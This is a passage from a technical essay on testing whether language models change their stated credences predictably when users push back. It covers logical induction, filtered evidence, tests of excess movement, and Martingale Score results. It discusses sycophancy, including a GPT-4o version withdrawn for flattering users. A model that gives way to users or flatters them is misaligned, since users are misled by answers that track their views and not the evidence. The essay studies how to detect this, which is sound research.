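Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who has already worked out every logical consequence of their beliefs, which no real reasoner has done. A person in a hurry might say there is a 60% chance that 2,047 is prime. When somebody points out that 23 × 89 = 2,047, their credence drops to zero, although they could have calculated this themselves. Similarly, a user can point out that two of the model's earlier answers conflict, or that its view of the army's power over the Japanese cabinet implies a lower chance of surrender than it gave. A large change of mind in response to a message with no new facts is therefore not always capitulation.

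*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, answers a version of the question of whether limited reasoning also excuses changes that a reasoner can foresee. It defines a logical inductor, a process that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them daily as it works out more consequences of its axioms. The probabilities behave like market prices, and the defining condition is that no trader with limited computing power can exploit the market. For example, a logical inductor learns to give about 10% to the claim that some very distant digit of π is a 7. It keeps that figure until it has the resources to determine the digit, and the probability then goes to 0 or 100%.

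The theorem that matters here is called No Expected Net Update:

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)]

On day n, a logical inductor gives a probability to φₙ, the nth statement in a list that a program can write out efficiently. It also has an expectation, on day n, of the probability it will give φₙ on a later day f(n). The difference between the two shrinks to zero as n grows. So conservation of expected evidence holds in the long run, even when the only thing that changes is how long the reasoner has thought. As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains, logical inductors don't expect their future beliefs to be wrong, on net, in any particular direction.

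The theorem holds only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes, and it concerns a whole list of statements rather than any one of them. On a particular day the inductor may still expect its probability for a particular statement to rise, because it hasn't yet learned the pattern the statement belongs to. Language models are not logical inductors, so we can't use the theorem to judge how close any of them comes to this behaviour.

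The result still considerably weakens the excuse of limited reasoning, which explains why an argument without new facts can change a credence, but not why the changes should keep going in the same direction. A reasoner who noticed that the consequences it overlooks usually favour the objector could lower its initial credences to compensate. A model might never have had the chance to notice this pattern, but a researcher can put a record of its past changes in the prompt.

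The No Expected Net Update theorem suits contested questions well because it applies even to statements that will never be settled. The paper's calibration results, which compare probabilities with how often statements turn out to be true, cover only statements that the axioms eventually prove or disprove.

The paper also identifies a type of claim that testers should avoid, such as "this model will assign this claim a probability below 80% at ten o'clock tomorrow". Such a claim is false if the model is confident in it at that time and true if it is not. A logical inductor given a series of these claims assigns them probabilities that approach 80%. If it learned that its future self would assign one of them exactly 80%, it would conclude that the claim was false, so it could not just adopt its later credence. Questions about how a model will answer later can therefore break the rule for reasons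 unrelated to sycophancy.

### Evidence that is hard to interpret

The most serious challenge to the rule comes from evidence that even a careful person can't be sure how to read. In *The Externalist’s Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, Salow asks whether someone who wants to believe that their colleagues like them could investigate the question in a slanted way. He calls an inquiry biased toward a claim if it can be expected, on average, to increase the support that the person's evidence gives the claim.

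Salow argues that nobody can knowingly bias an inquiry in this sense. He sets aside tricks that exploit a person's own irrationality, such as printing the case against a claim in Comic Sans, because they change the person's verdict without changing the evidence. He also leaves open whether someone could bias an inquiry in which they collect no new evidence and only work out what the old evidence supports, as in many conversations with a language model.

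His argument depends on what he calls an access principle, which says that your evidence must always settle whether something is part of it. Kevin Dorst, in *Rational Polarization* (2023), gives an example where this seems doubtful. Someone tosses a fair coin, then shows you a string of letters with gaps. If the coin landed heads, an English word fits the string, as "planet" fits P_A_ET, and if it landed tails, no word fits. You have a few seconds to look. If you find a word, you know that the coin landed heads. If you don't, perhaps there is none, or perhaps you missed one you should have seen, and it's hard to know how confident to be.

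In a simplified version with invented figures, suppose your evidence supports heads at 100% if there is a word, and leaves you at 50% if there is none, because you might have missed one. Before looking, you can calculate that the average will be 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%. The search can raise your credence in heads but can't lower it, so you can foresee an average rise of 25 points.

The obvious objection is that failing to find a word is itself evidence. If you start out 50% confident that there is a word, and you know that you find half of the words that exist, you have a 25% chance of finding one. Finding one raises your confidence to 100%, and failing should lower it to one in three. Your expected confidence is then 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 33.3% = 50%, so there is no foreseeable rise. Dorst answers that "I didn't find one" doesn't fully describe your evidence. Some strings feel more word-like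 than others, and that feeling is also evidence, but you can't be sure how much it should count for.

Philosophers have drawn different conclusions from cases with this structure. Salow considers the possibility of deliberate self-persuasion absurd and concludes that the access principle must be true. *Updating for Externalists* starts with "externalists", who deny the principle. It agrees with Salow that externalists who updated by Bayes' theorem could design experiments guaranteed to raise a credence as high as they liked, so it recommends that they use a different updating rule.

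Dorst accepts that some predictable shifts in opinion are rational, but only if the person can expect each step to make them more accurate. He proves that a series of such steps can still move a person's opinion in a foreseeable direction. He also reports an experiment with word searches in which the opinions of people looking for evidence of heads and people looking for evidence of tails diverged. The experiment supports his claim that opinions do shift this way, but whether they should is still a philosophical question.

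Pushback often starts a search of this type. When a user says "I think there's a mistake in your reasoning", the model looks for one. A mistake is easy to recognise once found, while an unsuccessful search is hard to interpret, so the model's credence might fall on average for the reason Dorst gives. The same model would become more confident on average when another user asked it to look for further support, so to an observer its behaviour would look just like sycophancy.

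Researchers have some ways to tell the two apart. This kind of ambiguity requires a search, so it can't justify a fall in confidence when the user only repeats "I disagree" and the model looks for nothing. A researcher could also tell the model how often it finds mistakes in sound and unsound arguments, which would make a failed search easier to interpret. Dorst requires each step to improve expected accuracy, so the same habit should also improve answers to similar questions that have an answer key. If it makes those answers worse, it's hard to defend on questions where nobody can check.

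### A user who reports only one side

Most people who argue with a model mention what supports their view and leave out the rest. Salow discusses a jury that has just heard a fairly compelling case from the prosecution. The jurors knew all along that the prosecutor would present only incriminating facts. If the facts are no more damning than they should have expected, the jurors should not yet lean toward guilt. He applies the same reasoning to the philosopher Derek Parfit's suggestion that someone who wants to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. A reader who expects impressive arguments from a one-sided book should move toward its conclusion only if the arguments are more impressive than expected.

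In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the related point that a listener must take into account how a speaker chose what to report. Coin flips show how large the effect can be. Suppose a biased coin lands on its favoured side two times out of three, and you think it is equally likely to favour heads or tails. A user who has seen ten flips truthfully tells you that three particular flips landed heads. How confident you should now be that the coin favours heads depends on how the user picked those three.

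| How the user chose what to report | Likelihood ratio for a heads bias | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Three flips at random | 8 | 89% |
| Any three heads, if there were at least three | 1.4 | 59% |
| Every head there was | 1/16 | 6% |

In the last case the other seven flips must have been tails, so the user's three pieces of supporting evidence should convince you of the opposite. Arguments about history are less clear-cut, but a model that asks for the best reasons against its answer and receives three weak ones has similar grounds for becoming more confident in that answer.

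Correcting for a speaker's selection of evidence is difficult because the listener has to consider everything the speaker might have said and didn't. Abram Demski argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) that, under certain assumptions, a listener with computable beliefs can't keep them entirely consistent while thinking that an honest speaker might report almost any selection of truths. Any real listener must therefore use approximations, and one who corrects too little for selection will drift toward the views of whoever is speaking.

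Selective evidence excuses a model's drift only when the information available to the model doesn't show that the evidence is one-sided. A user who pastes in three newspaper articles without comment may have picked them at random or may have left out ten others, and a reasonable guess about which can turn out wrong. But a user who begins "You're wrong, because" has shown that they will choose facts that support their own view. If the model still treats those facts as a random sample, and does so with users on both sides of a question, selection explains its drift but does not justify it.

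### Whether a moral stance is a credence

The rule concerns probabilities, and many contested questions don't obviously have any. Asked whether a country should abolish the death penalty, a model might answer "70% yes", but it is unclear what that number is a probability of. If moral claims are true or false, the number is a credence and the rule applies. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer argued that moral statements express feelings and are neither true nor false. On his view, the 70% might measure how strongly the model favours abolition, and strength of feeling needn't follow the rule. Someone who mildly enjoys opera can expect to love it after a season of performances without having any reason to love it today.

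In *Evaluation, Uncertainty and Motivation* (2002), Michael Smith raises a difficulty for views like Ayer's. People can be more or less sure that something is wrong, and they can also think it more or less seriously wrong. Someone may doubt that eating meat is wrong but believe that if it is, it's terribly wrong. A single strength of feeling can't represent both how sure they are and how serious they think the wrong would be. This is a reason to think that people have something like credences about morality, though defenders of Ayer's approach can look for a richer account of feelings.

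Even if moral stances are credences, it may be unclear whether a foreseen change would be an improvement. Briggs imagines an agnostic considering a university where every professor thinks that people may choose what to believe. The agnostic is 90% sure that studying there would make them believe in God. They should ignore this forecast if the university would corrupt their judgment, but if it would teach them to notice evidence they now miss, they should already be more inclined to believe. The same question arises when a model predicts that a user will change its stance on the death penalty, and deciding whether the conversation would be pressure or education may itself depend on moral views.

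Goldstein's derivation of the rule may help here, because it starts from preferences between gambles. By analogy, a model shouldn't recommend keeping the death penalty if it is certain that, whatever the user says, it will no longer recommend this after the next conversation. The analogy fails for honest changes of taste, like the opera-goer's. But a taste that shifts toward each new user's is a poor basis for advice.

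A researcher can avoid much of this dispute by choosing claims that are true or false even though nobody can check them, such as "abolition would have raised the murder rate in 1990" or "most citizens would support abolition after a week of hearing both sides." The researcher should also separate questions about the world from requests for advice. If a user asks whether to take a job and then explains that they care more about free time than money, the model should change its recommendation, because the right advice depends on the user's values.

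### Which exceptions would excuse drift toward the objector

*Superconditioning* (2024) proves that a person's shift from a prior to a set of possible posteriors can be represented as conditioning on evidence if and only if the prior and the posteriors satisfy a general form of the reflection principle. If a language model's prior and full set of possible later credences violate this principle, its drift can't be explained as conditioning on information in users' objections that researchers can't see. A defender of the model would then have to argue that it was right not to condition, that it was unable to, or that its numbers were never credences.

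Ambiguous evidence best supports the first of these arguments. If Dorst is right, a model that honestly searches for flaws whenever a user asks could drift toward the views of users who object and still be reasoning well. This defence is weak when an objection gives the model nothing to search for, and it fails if the same habit makes answers less accurate on questions researchers can check. Lost context can also justify a shift, but only in conversations long enough for the model to lose some of it. A model can reasonably predict that it will capitulate, but this doesn't justify capitulating. Neither limited reasoning nor one-sided evidence justifies a drift that continues after the model has seen its record and can tell which side the user is on. For moral questions, the defence succeeds if the answers express attitudes, and the researcher then has to find a factual question to ask instead.

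## What tests of human forecasts found

Economists have tested people for foreseeable changes of mind since the 1980s, often without waiting to learn the outcomes.

### Revisions that predict the next revision

Suppose an analyst forecasts next year's average oil price and updates the forecast every month. If a $3 cut in March makes another cut in April predictable, she has violated conservation of expected evidence. Her successive revisions should therefore be uncorrelated. Nordhaus (1987) turned this into a test in *Forecasting Efficiency*. He calls forecasts weakly efficient if neither their revisions nor their final errors are correlated with past revisions. Only the check on errors requires knowing the outcome.

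Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and in 50 of them successive revisions were positively correlated. Efficient forecasters would have produced a positive correlation only about half the time. One recession or oil shock can affect many forecasts at once, so the tests probably amount to fewer than 51 independent pieces of evidence. Still, the pattern suggests that the forecasters adjusted too slowly, spreading a change over several revisions when they could have made it in one.

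A positive correlation is harder to interpret when the forecast is an average of many people's forecasts. Nordhaus and Durlauf, in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, studied about 1,200 adjustments from 1978 to 1982 by four major forecasters and by the forecasters' consensus. A consensus can drift predictably even if every member is rational, because some members hear the news later than others. The same problem is likely to arise when a researcher averages the credences of several language models.

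A model that concedes a little more each time the user repeats an objection would have positively correlated revisions, like Nordhaus's forecasters, while one that swings back and forth would have negatively correlated revisions. A single conversation usually has too few revisions to estimate the correlation well. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) dealt with a similar shortage by pooling revisions across events, and a researcher could pool conversations in the same way.

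### How much movement the uncertainty allows

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, &amp; Rational Updating*, a working paper that became an article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2021, propose a test based on the size of the changes. Let p be a person's present credence and p′ their next one. The movement in that step is (p′ − p)². Their uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a credence of 50% and zero at certainty. Subtracting the fall in uncertainty from the movement gives

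(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1) × (p − p′)

The person already knows p, so 2p − 1 is a fixed number. Conservation of expected evidence requires p − p′ to average zero, and the whole product then averages zero too. Adding up the steps gives

expected total movement = expected total fall in p(1 − p)

In an example from the paper, someone watches two fair coin tosses and tracks the probability that both land heads. It starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero and stays there, for a total movement of 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to 100% or zero, for a total of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

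The equation holds over any part of a series, even one that ends before the truth is known. Movement beyond what the equation allows is excess movement. The factor 2p − 1 is positive above 50% and negative below it, so excess movement appears when credences tend to move back toward 50%.

### A model that keeps changing its mind

A model's credence that Japan would have surrendered without the atomic bombs might alternate between 50% and 70% as the user argues, relents and argues again. After any even number of steps the net change is zero, so a test of average drift finds nothing. But each step adds 0.2², or 0.04, of movement. Seven steps add 0.28, which is more than a coherent reasoner who starts at 50% can expect even if it eventually learns the truth. The movement expected over these seven steps is much smaller, because the model ends at 70% and its uncertainty has fallen by only 0.04.

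All of the excess comes from the steps back down. Going from 50% to 70% adds 0.04 of movement and removes 0.04 of uncertainty, so the two balance. Going from 70% to 50% adds another 0.04 of movement and restores the 0.04 of uncertainty, for an excess of 0.08. A step that starts at exactly 50% always balances, whatever the next credence is. Augenblick and Rabin point out that someone who always moved from 50% to 75% would clearly violate the rule, but the test wouldn't detect it.

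A single long run of flip-flopping can also happen by chance. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, for a coherent person who starts at 50%, total movement reaches 5 at most 5% of the time, and they use a bound on its variance to lower this cutoff to 2.69. Even reaching 2.69 takes 68 steps at 0.04 per step. A researcher therefore needs many conversations in which such swings are typical. Researchers usually test whether average excess movement differs from zero, and Augenblick and Rabin recommend this test only when total movement across the sample is at least 3.

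Nordhaus's test would also detect a perfectly regular alternation, because every rise follows a fall. To compare the methods on less obvious faults, Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who receive a long series of signals, each right 75% of the time. The table gives the share of 100-person samples in which each test detected the fault.

| Simulated fault | Excess movement | Correlation with the previous change | Average drift |
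|---|---|---|---|
| Overreacting to new signals | 62% | 14% | 3% |
| Underreacting to new signals | 63% | 14% | 8% |
| Giving too little weight to the prior | 70% | 24% | 3% |
| Giving too much weight to the prior | 100% | 87% | 10% |
| Starting at 60% when 50% is correct | 6% | 6% | 52% |

Measuring average drift worked best when the fault was a wrong starting point, which pushes later credences in a known direction. The authors expect the same for a person who drifts toward one particular answer, but the researcher would have to know which answer. In an experiment on pushback, the researcher knows this because the user has taken a side.

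Excess movement can hide capitulation. A model at 70% that falls to 50% for an opponent has an excess of 0.08. If it rises to 90% for a supporter, the excess is −0.08, so the two cancel out when there are equal numbers of opponents and supporters, as they can in the branch equation. A slow slide is also hard to detect. If a user talks a model up from 50% to 90% in forty one-point steps, its total movement is only 0.004 while its uncertainty falls by 0.16, so the test would show too little movement. Researchers should therefore calculate excess movement separately for each side and also measure average drift.

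### Forecasters, an algorithm and a betting market

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 593,218 probabilities that 3,408 volunteers had given for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The organisers encouraged the volunteers to update their forecasts and paid them for taking part, not for accuracy. The forecasts' movement was 1.20 times the fall in uncertainty, or 20% too much. This calculation treats each outcome as a final credence of zero or 100%. Without the outcomes, the ratio was 1.32. That figure is more relevant to contested questions because they have no outcome to add to the series.

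Excess movement also seems to be a personal trait. A forecaster's excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.23 with their excess movement in the second half, and the correlation was 0.71 among those who made an above-average number of forecasts. A few surprising events that shifted everyone's credences wouldn't easily explain why the same people kept showing more excess movement than others.

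The paper also tested the baseball website Fangraphs, whose algorithm estimates each team's chance of winning after every play. Over 11,753 games, the movement in its probabilities was 0.93 times the fall in uncertainty, so they moved slightly too little. The algorithm appears to look up how often teams in similar situations went on to win, which makes it well calibrated. But if it uses only the current score, it ignores how the game reached that score, and its probabilities can then change in predictable ways. Even checking the probabilities against game results might not reveal this fault, because each probability is reasonable on its own.

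Prices on Betfair, a British betting exchange, came closest to the rule. Across more than 7 million prices from 286,257 sporting contests, the ratio was 1.046, and excluding very small trades lowered it to 1.012. With that much data, even 1.046 differs from 1 by far more than chance would explain. Researchers can also easily generate large samples of conversations with a language model, so they should report the size of a violation as well as its statistical significance.

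### How noise imitates a change of mind

Suppose a model's underlying credence stays at 70%, but each figure it reports has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two reports contains both errors, so each step adds 2 × 0.05², or 0.005, of apparent movement. The errors also lower the measured uncertainty slightly, but by the same amount at the start and the end, so they don't affect the measured fall in uncertainty. After fifty steps, the apparent movement totals 0.25, even though the underlying credence hasn't changed.

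Augenblick and Rabin derive this bias and ask how much noise it would take to produce their results. They do not subtract the bias from those results. In one simulation, errors of about this size raised the ratio from 1 to 1.084. The errors would need a standard deviation of about 0.13 at a credence of 50% to explain the forecasters' ratio of 1.20, and Augenblick and Rabin find errors that large implausible. Rounding had a smaller and less predictable effect. Rounding to the nearest 5% gave ratios between 0.986 and 1.05, depending on how strong the signals were.

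They also argue that if a person's real opinion fluctuates at random, the excess movement is a genuine fault and shouldn't be removed. That is reasonable for a general test of rationality, but a researcher studying sycophancy needs to know whether the user caused the movement. The researcher can ask the same question many times at the same point in a conversation, measure how much the answers vary, and subtract twice that variance from the movement at each step. Averaging 25 independent answers at each point would also work, reducing the false movement from 0.005 to 0.0002 per step.

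In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate the noise from the series itself. An error that raises one report makes the change before it look too high and the change after it too low, so noise makes successive changes negatively correlated. They use this correlation to calculate how much movement to subtract. On a simulated coherent reasoner with added noise, the correction reduced excess movement from 0.024 to about zero. They also correct the regression slope that He and colleagues use, because noise biases it toward apparent overreaction.

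However, this correction doesn't suit studies of flip-flopping, because flip-flopping produces the same negative correlation. For the model that alternates between 50% and 70%, the true excess averages 0.04 per step. The correction would subtract 0.08 and leave −0.04, so a model that changes its forecast at every step would appear to move too little. Asking the same question repeatedly avoids this problem because it measures noise without assuming that the model is coherent.

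Akke and colleagues used the corrected test on five language models that chose chemistry and biology experiments over ten rounds. A separate model read their reasoning and estimated how strongly they believed in each option. All five changed their beliefs too much in response to new results, and about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds. But the estimated beliefs were overconfident, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the five models were overconfident or the separate model had misjudged their beliefs. Such misjudgments alone could have produced some of the excess movement. The experiments also involved no user and no pushback, so the result concerns overreaction to data rather than giving way to a person.

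### What people provide as a baseline

Nordhaus's forecasters revised too slowly, while the geopolitical volunteers changed their forecasts too much. Akke and colleagues cite card-drawing experiments in which people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, which may explain part of the difference. A familiar argument about a contested question is usually weak evidence, so people might well overreact to one.

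A language model with a little excess movement is therefore not unusually irrational by human standards. The volunteers' average excess was 0.0137 per revision, or 0.0098 without the outcomes, compared with 0.04 per step for the model that alternates between 50% and 70%. Subtracting the fall in uncertainty from the movement is more useful than dividing by it on contested questions, where uncertainty may hardly fall. The alternating model is back where it started after six steps, so calculating its ratio would mean dividing by zero.

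But the volunteers were responding to news over weeks or months, while the model would be responding to objections within minutes. The volunteers' figures give a rough idea of how unstable human credences are, but don't show how much people change their credences when someone objects. To measure that, a researcher would need to give people and models the same questions and objections, and measure their credences in the same way.

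## Predictable drift in models reasoning without a user

A language model's credence in a claim can drift as it reasons, even without a user. Suppose a model starts at 70% and would have reached 75% by reasoning alone, but a user objects and it ends at 60%. Its credence fell by 10 points, but the objection lowered it by 15. If the model had started at 30%, would have reached 25% alone, and ended at 15% after the objection, the user would have caused only 10 of the 15 points of decline. A researcher therefore has to measure the drift that occurs without a user before attributing any of the change to pushback.

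### How large the drift is

The Martingale Score of He and colleagues is the slope β₁ in their regression of the change in credence on the prior credence. A score of 0.1 means a claim whose prior credence is 10 points higher than another's gains 1 point more on average.

They calculated it for six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. The questions came from three domains. The forecasting questions came from the prediction websites Metaculus and Polymarket and were about events too recent for the models to have seen in training. The questions of value came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. For paper review, the model had to decide whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews.

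The models reasoned either by chain of thought, writing out the steps before answering, or by debate, in which two copies of a model argued opposite sides. He and colleagues also varied the instructions. They told the model to consider that it might be wrong, told it to argue only for what it already believed (the "prior-conforming" prompt), or gave it neither instruction. A separate judge model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, read the reasoning and assigned a credence after each step.

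Six models and three prompts make 18 settings for each domain and method.

| Domain | Positive scores, chain of thought | Average score, chain of thought | Positive scores, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 18 of 18 | 0.037 | 6 of 18 |
| Paper review | 15 of 18 | 0.086 | 18 of 18 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 18 of 18 | 0.103 | 17 of 18 |

Of the 54 chain-of-thought scores, 51 were positive, 48 of them significantly. The three negative scores all came from paper review with the prior-conforming prompt. The average of 0.086 for paper review seems to have been calculated without their minus signs, and including them lowers it to about 0.057. He et al. conclude that debate reduces entrenchment, but the effect depends on the domain. In forecasting, none of the debate scores differed significantly from zero, while in paper review they averaged 0.14.

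These scores describe a single step of reasoning, so even a small score can produce a larger shift over several steps. If credences move away from 50% with a slope of 0.103, a claim at 60% goes to about 61% after one step and 66% after five, although the model has only kept reasoning.

### Entrenchment is not capitulation

A positive slope is a sign of entrenchment, but a model could give in to every user whether it is strongly entrenched or not entrenched at all.

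In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users so much that the company withdrew it. He et al. tested this version before it was withdrawn. With chain of thought and no special prompt, it scored 0.016 on forecasting and 0.070 on r/ChangeMyView, compared with 0.002 and 0.067 for the version they tested in May. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed somewhat between the two tests, but the sycophantic version's scores were almost normal. This is unsurprising, because no user took part in the conversations.

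The score also leaves out the intercept β₀, although He and colleagues' proof implies that it too should be zero for a reasoner who satisfies the martingale property. The sign of the intercept depends on how the researcher words the claims. A model that drifts toward "yes" on every question would have a positive intercept, but one that drifts toward leniency would not if half the claims were worded for leniency and half against it.

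### Other explanations for a positive slope

He and colleagues instruct the judge, GPT-4o, to give its own credence as an independent observer who has read the reasoning so far. Its first rating comes before any reasoning, so that rating is GPT-4o's opinion of the question even when another model did the reasoning. The study therefore measures something closer to the effect of a model's reasoning on a reader than to the model's own change of mind. He and colleagues argue that a model's stated confidence is unreliable and that expressed beliefs are what users see. This is a fair reason to use a judge, but the effect on a reader can still differ from the change in the model's own beliefs.

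The judge also sees all the steps at once, though it is instructed to rate each one using only that step and the ones before it. If the ending influences its ratings of earlier steps, that alone will produce a positive slope. Suppose that true starting credences vary between questions with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that reasoning changes them by amounts with a standard deviation of 0.1, in no predictable direction. If the judge's rating of the starting credence is shifted a fifth of the way toward the final one, reasoning that ends high will seem to have started higher than it did. The slope is then about 0.04, slightly more than the forecasting average.

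He and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of three other models and two people, and found correlations of 0.72 to 0.88. But the people did the task the same way as the judge, so they could have made the same mistake. Hiding the later steps until the judge has rated the earlier ones would show whether this happened.

Pooling questions also assumes that the model's priors match how often the claims are true. Suppose a model gives 60% to claims that are true 65% of the time, and 40% to claims that are true 35% of the time. For each claim, its reasoning turns up one consideration that points the right way 70% of the time, and the model updates on it by Bayes' theorem. Under the model's own priors, the expected change is zero. But its average credence will rise to 60.8% in the first group and fall to 39.2% in the second, which gives a slope of almost 0.08. The model would look entrenched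 even though its priors were only too cautious. Overconfident priors would produce a negative slope for the same reason.

If caution were the explanation, the drift would make answers more accurate. He et al. checked accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. In forecasting by chain of thought, settings with a Martingale Score near zero had Brier scores slightly below 0.25, while a Martingale Score of 0.04 went with a Brier score above 0.25. The more entrenched reasoning was therefore less accurate than always answering 50%, which counts against caution as the explanation.

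He and colleagues call this link causal, and they controlled for the model, prompt, domain and method. But they compared settings, and something that makes a setting prone to entrenchment may also reduce accuracy in other ways. They acknowledge that they did not demonstrate the link in paper review, possibly because acceptance decisions are noisy, and r/ChangeMyView has no outcomes to check. The evidence that a high score means bad reasoning therefore comes from forecasting, the domain that least resembles contested questions.

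### How noise imitates yielding

Random errors in measured credences push the slope down. If a starting credence is measured too high by chance, the next measurement will probably be lower, and the reverse holds if it is measured too low. A model that gives way to a user who disputes every answer shows the same pattern.

Suppose that the true credences have a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, that none of them changes, and that each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected slope is

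−(error variance) / (true variance + error variance) = −0.01 / (0.04 + 0.01) = −0.2

If the typical claim is at 50%, a claim measured at 90% would fall by 8 points on average, even though none of the model's beliefs have changed.

Errors of this size are plausible. Two judges with independent errors of 0.1 would correlate at 0.8, and GPT-4o's correlations with the other three models were between 0.75 and 0.78. But some of that disagreement must come from lasting errors, such as one judge always being more sceptical about a particular claim. These cancel when the researcher subtracts one credence from another, so the bias in He and colleagues' data is probably smaller than this calculation suggests.

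Noise can't explain the reported positive slopes, because it biases the slope downward, and the real entrenchment may be greater than reported. In a study of pushback, noise would be more misleading, because it would make a steady model look compliant. This can be corrected by measuring the starting credence twice, using the first measurement as the predictor, and calculating the change from the second. If the two errors are independent, a model whose credence never changes then has an expected slope of zero. A real slope would still come out a fifth too small in this example, but with the right sign.

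### Adding the user's side

He and colleagues suggest extending their method to sycophancy, but they have not done so. One way would be to add the user's side to the regression:

change in credence = β₀ + β₁ × (prior credence) + β₂ × (user's side) + error

The side is +1 when the user argues for the claim, −1 when the user argues against it, and 0 when there is no user. If a model's credence goes from 60% to 80% with a supporter and to 40% with an opponent, β₂ is 0.2. The original score would not detect this, because the two shifts cancel at every starting credence. The conversations without a user show how much the model drifts when no user is arguing for either side.

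The researcher has to choose the user's side by a coin toss, before seeing the model's answer. A user who always objects will argue against claims the model considers likely and for claims it considers unlikely, so the user's side will be closely correlated with the prior credence, and the regression can't reliably separate the user's effect from entrenchment or noise. With a coin toss, the user will sometimes agree with the model, and those conversations are as informative as the others.

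A positive β₂ can reflect either capitulation or a sensible response to good arguments. As with the branch equation, the researcher can measure the prior credence after the user announces a side but before the user gives any arguments. A coherent model with accurate expectations about those arguments would then have a β₂ of zero. If β₂ is still 0.15, either the model gives way by a foreseeable amount or it misjudges how strong users' arguments tend to be. Showing the model a record of earlier conversations would help distinguish these explanations.

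A credence of 95% can't rise by 20 points, so β₂ will also depend on the model's prior. Estimating β₂ separately for low, medium and high priors avoids this problem. The test can't use changes in log-odds, which have no ceiling, because conservation of expected evidence holds for probabilities and not for log-odds.

### Models that continue their own data

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested language models for the martingale property before the Martingale Score was introduced. Their paper, *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied the test to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without further training.

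In Falck and colleagues' simplest experiment, the prompt contains the results of 50 tosses of a biased coin, and the model continues the sequence with tosses of its own. The generated tosses contain no information about the real coin, so the probability of heads, averaged over many continuations, should be the same for the hundredth generated toss as for the first. If it drifts, the model has changed its prediction based only on its own output, which the researchers call an introspective hallucination.

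They compared several models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and versions of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with a Bayesian reference model. Over 25 generated coin tosses, most models stayed within the reference model's range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 tosses, more of them drifted outside it. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed a text version in which each example stated whether a patient had a symptom and a disease.

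Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They recognise that failures over long sequences are weaker evidence than they look, because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each toss, it has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 tosses and a 63% chance within 100. They therefore gave more weight to short sequences, where models mostly passed the tests on coin tosses and mostly failed them on the other data. They also deliberately used artificial data so that they would know the right answer, but a list of coin tosses is very different from an argument about history.

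Language models also often reach different conclusions when the same independent examples appear in a different order, which a Bayesian would not do. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, argue that this doesn't rule out a Bayesian account. They find that models' predictions are closer to those of a Bayesian reference than to simple observed frequencies, and they trace the order effects to positional encoding, the part of a network that represents each word's position in the text. On this view, a model may be roughly Bayesian on average over orderings but still depart from Bayesian reasoning on the particular prompt a user gives it.

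When a model concedes a point after pushback, the concession becomes part of the text it reads before its next answer. If the model treats its own concession as new evidence, its credence can keep moving toward the user's view without further argument from the user.

### Drift that settles

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, looked for the same kind of drift in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, answering ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told each model to answer one question many times in a row, with its earlier answers still visible, and read the probability of each option directly from the model at every step.

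On a commonsense question, Llama's average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then levelled off. The drift shrank when the researchers began the list with five answers the model had given independently to the plain question. They suggest that a few earlier answers give the model a summary of its own uncertainty, and that the model is unstable until it has one. They could also reduce the drift by fine-tuning.

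The martingale property requires the average forecast to stay constant across steps, but a constant average doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a model's answers alternate between 50% and 70% in every run, with half the runs starting at 50% and half at 70%. The average is 60% at every step, yet anyone who has seen the last answer can predict the next move. A test for excess movement would detect this pattern.

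Kim and colleagues describe the level the model settles at as its true belief, but their accuracy figures make this hard to accept. On the commonsense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly and only 50% of the time when its answer came from a long unseeded sequence. Starting the sequence with five independent answers restored accuracy to 78%. Some of the early drift may therefore come from the odd format, and a model can settle on a worse answer than it would have given if asked directly. More stable answers also did not always have better calibrated probabilities. On the same questions, the five starting answers increased the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 13 points to 20, though the gap shrank on the other two question sets.

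Repeatedly asking a model for its credence can change that credence, so a test of pushback should control for the repetition. If a researcher asks five times during an argument, the comparison conversation should contain the same five requests and no argument. Otherwise, drift caused by repeated answering will look like an effect of the user's pushback.

### Confidence in debates between models

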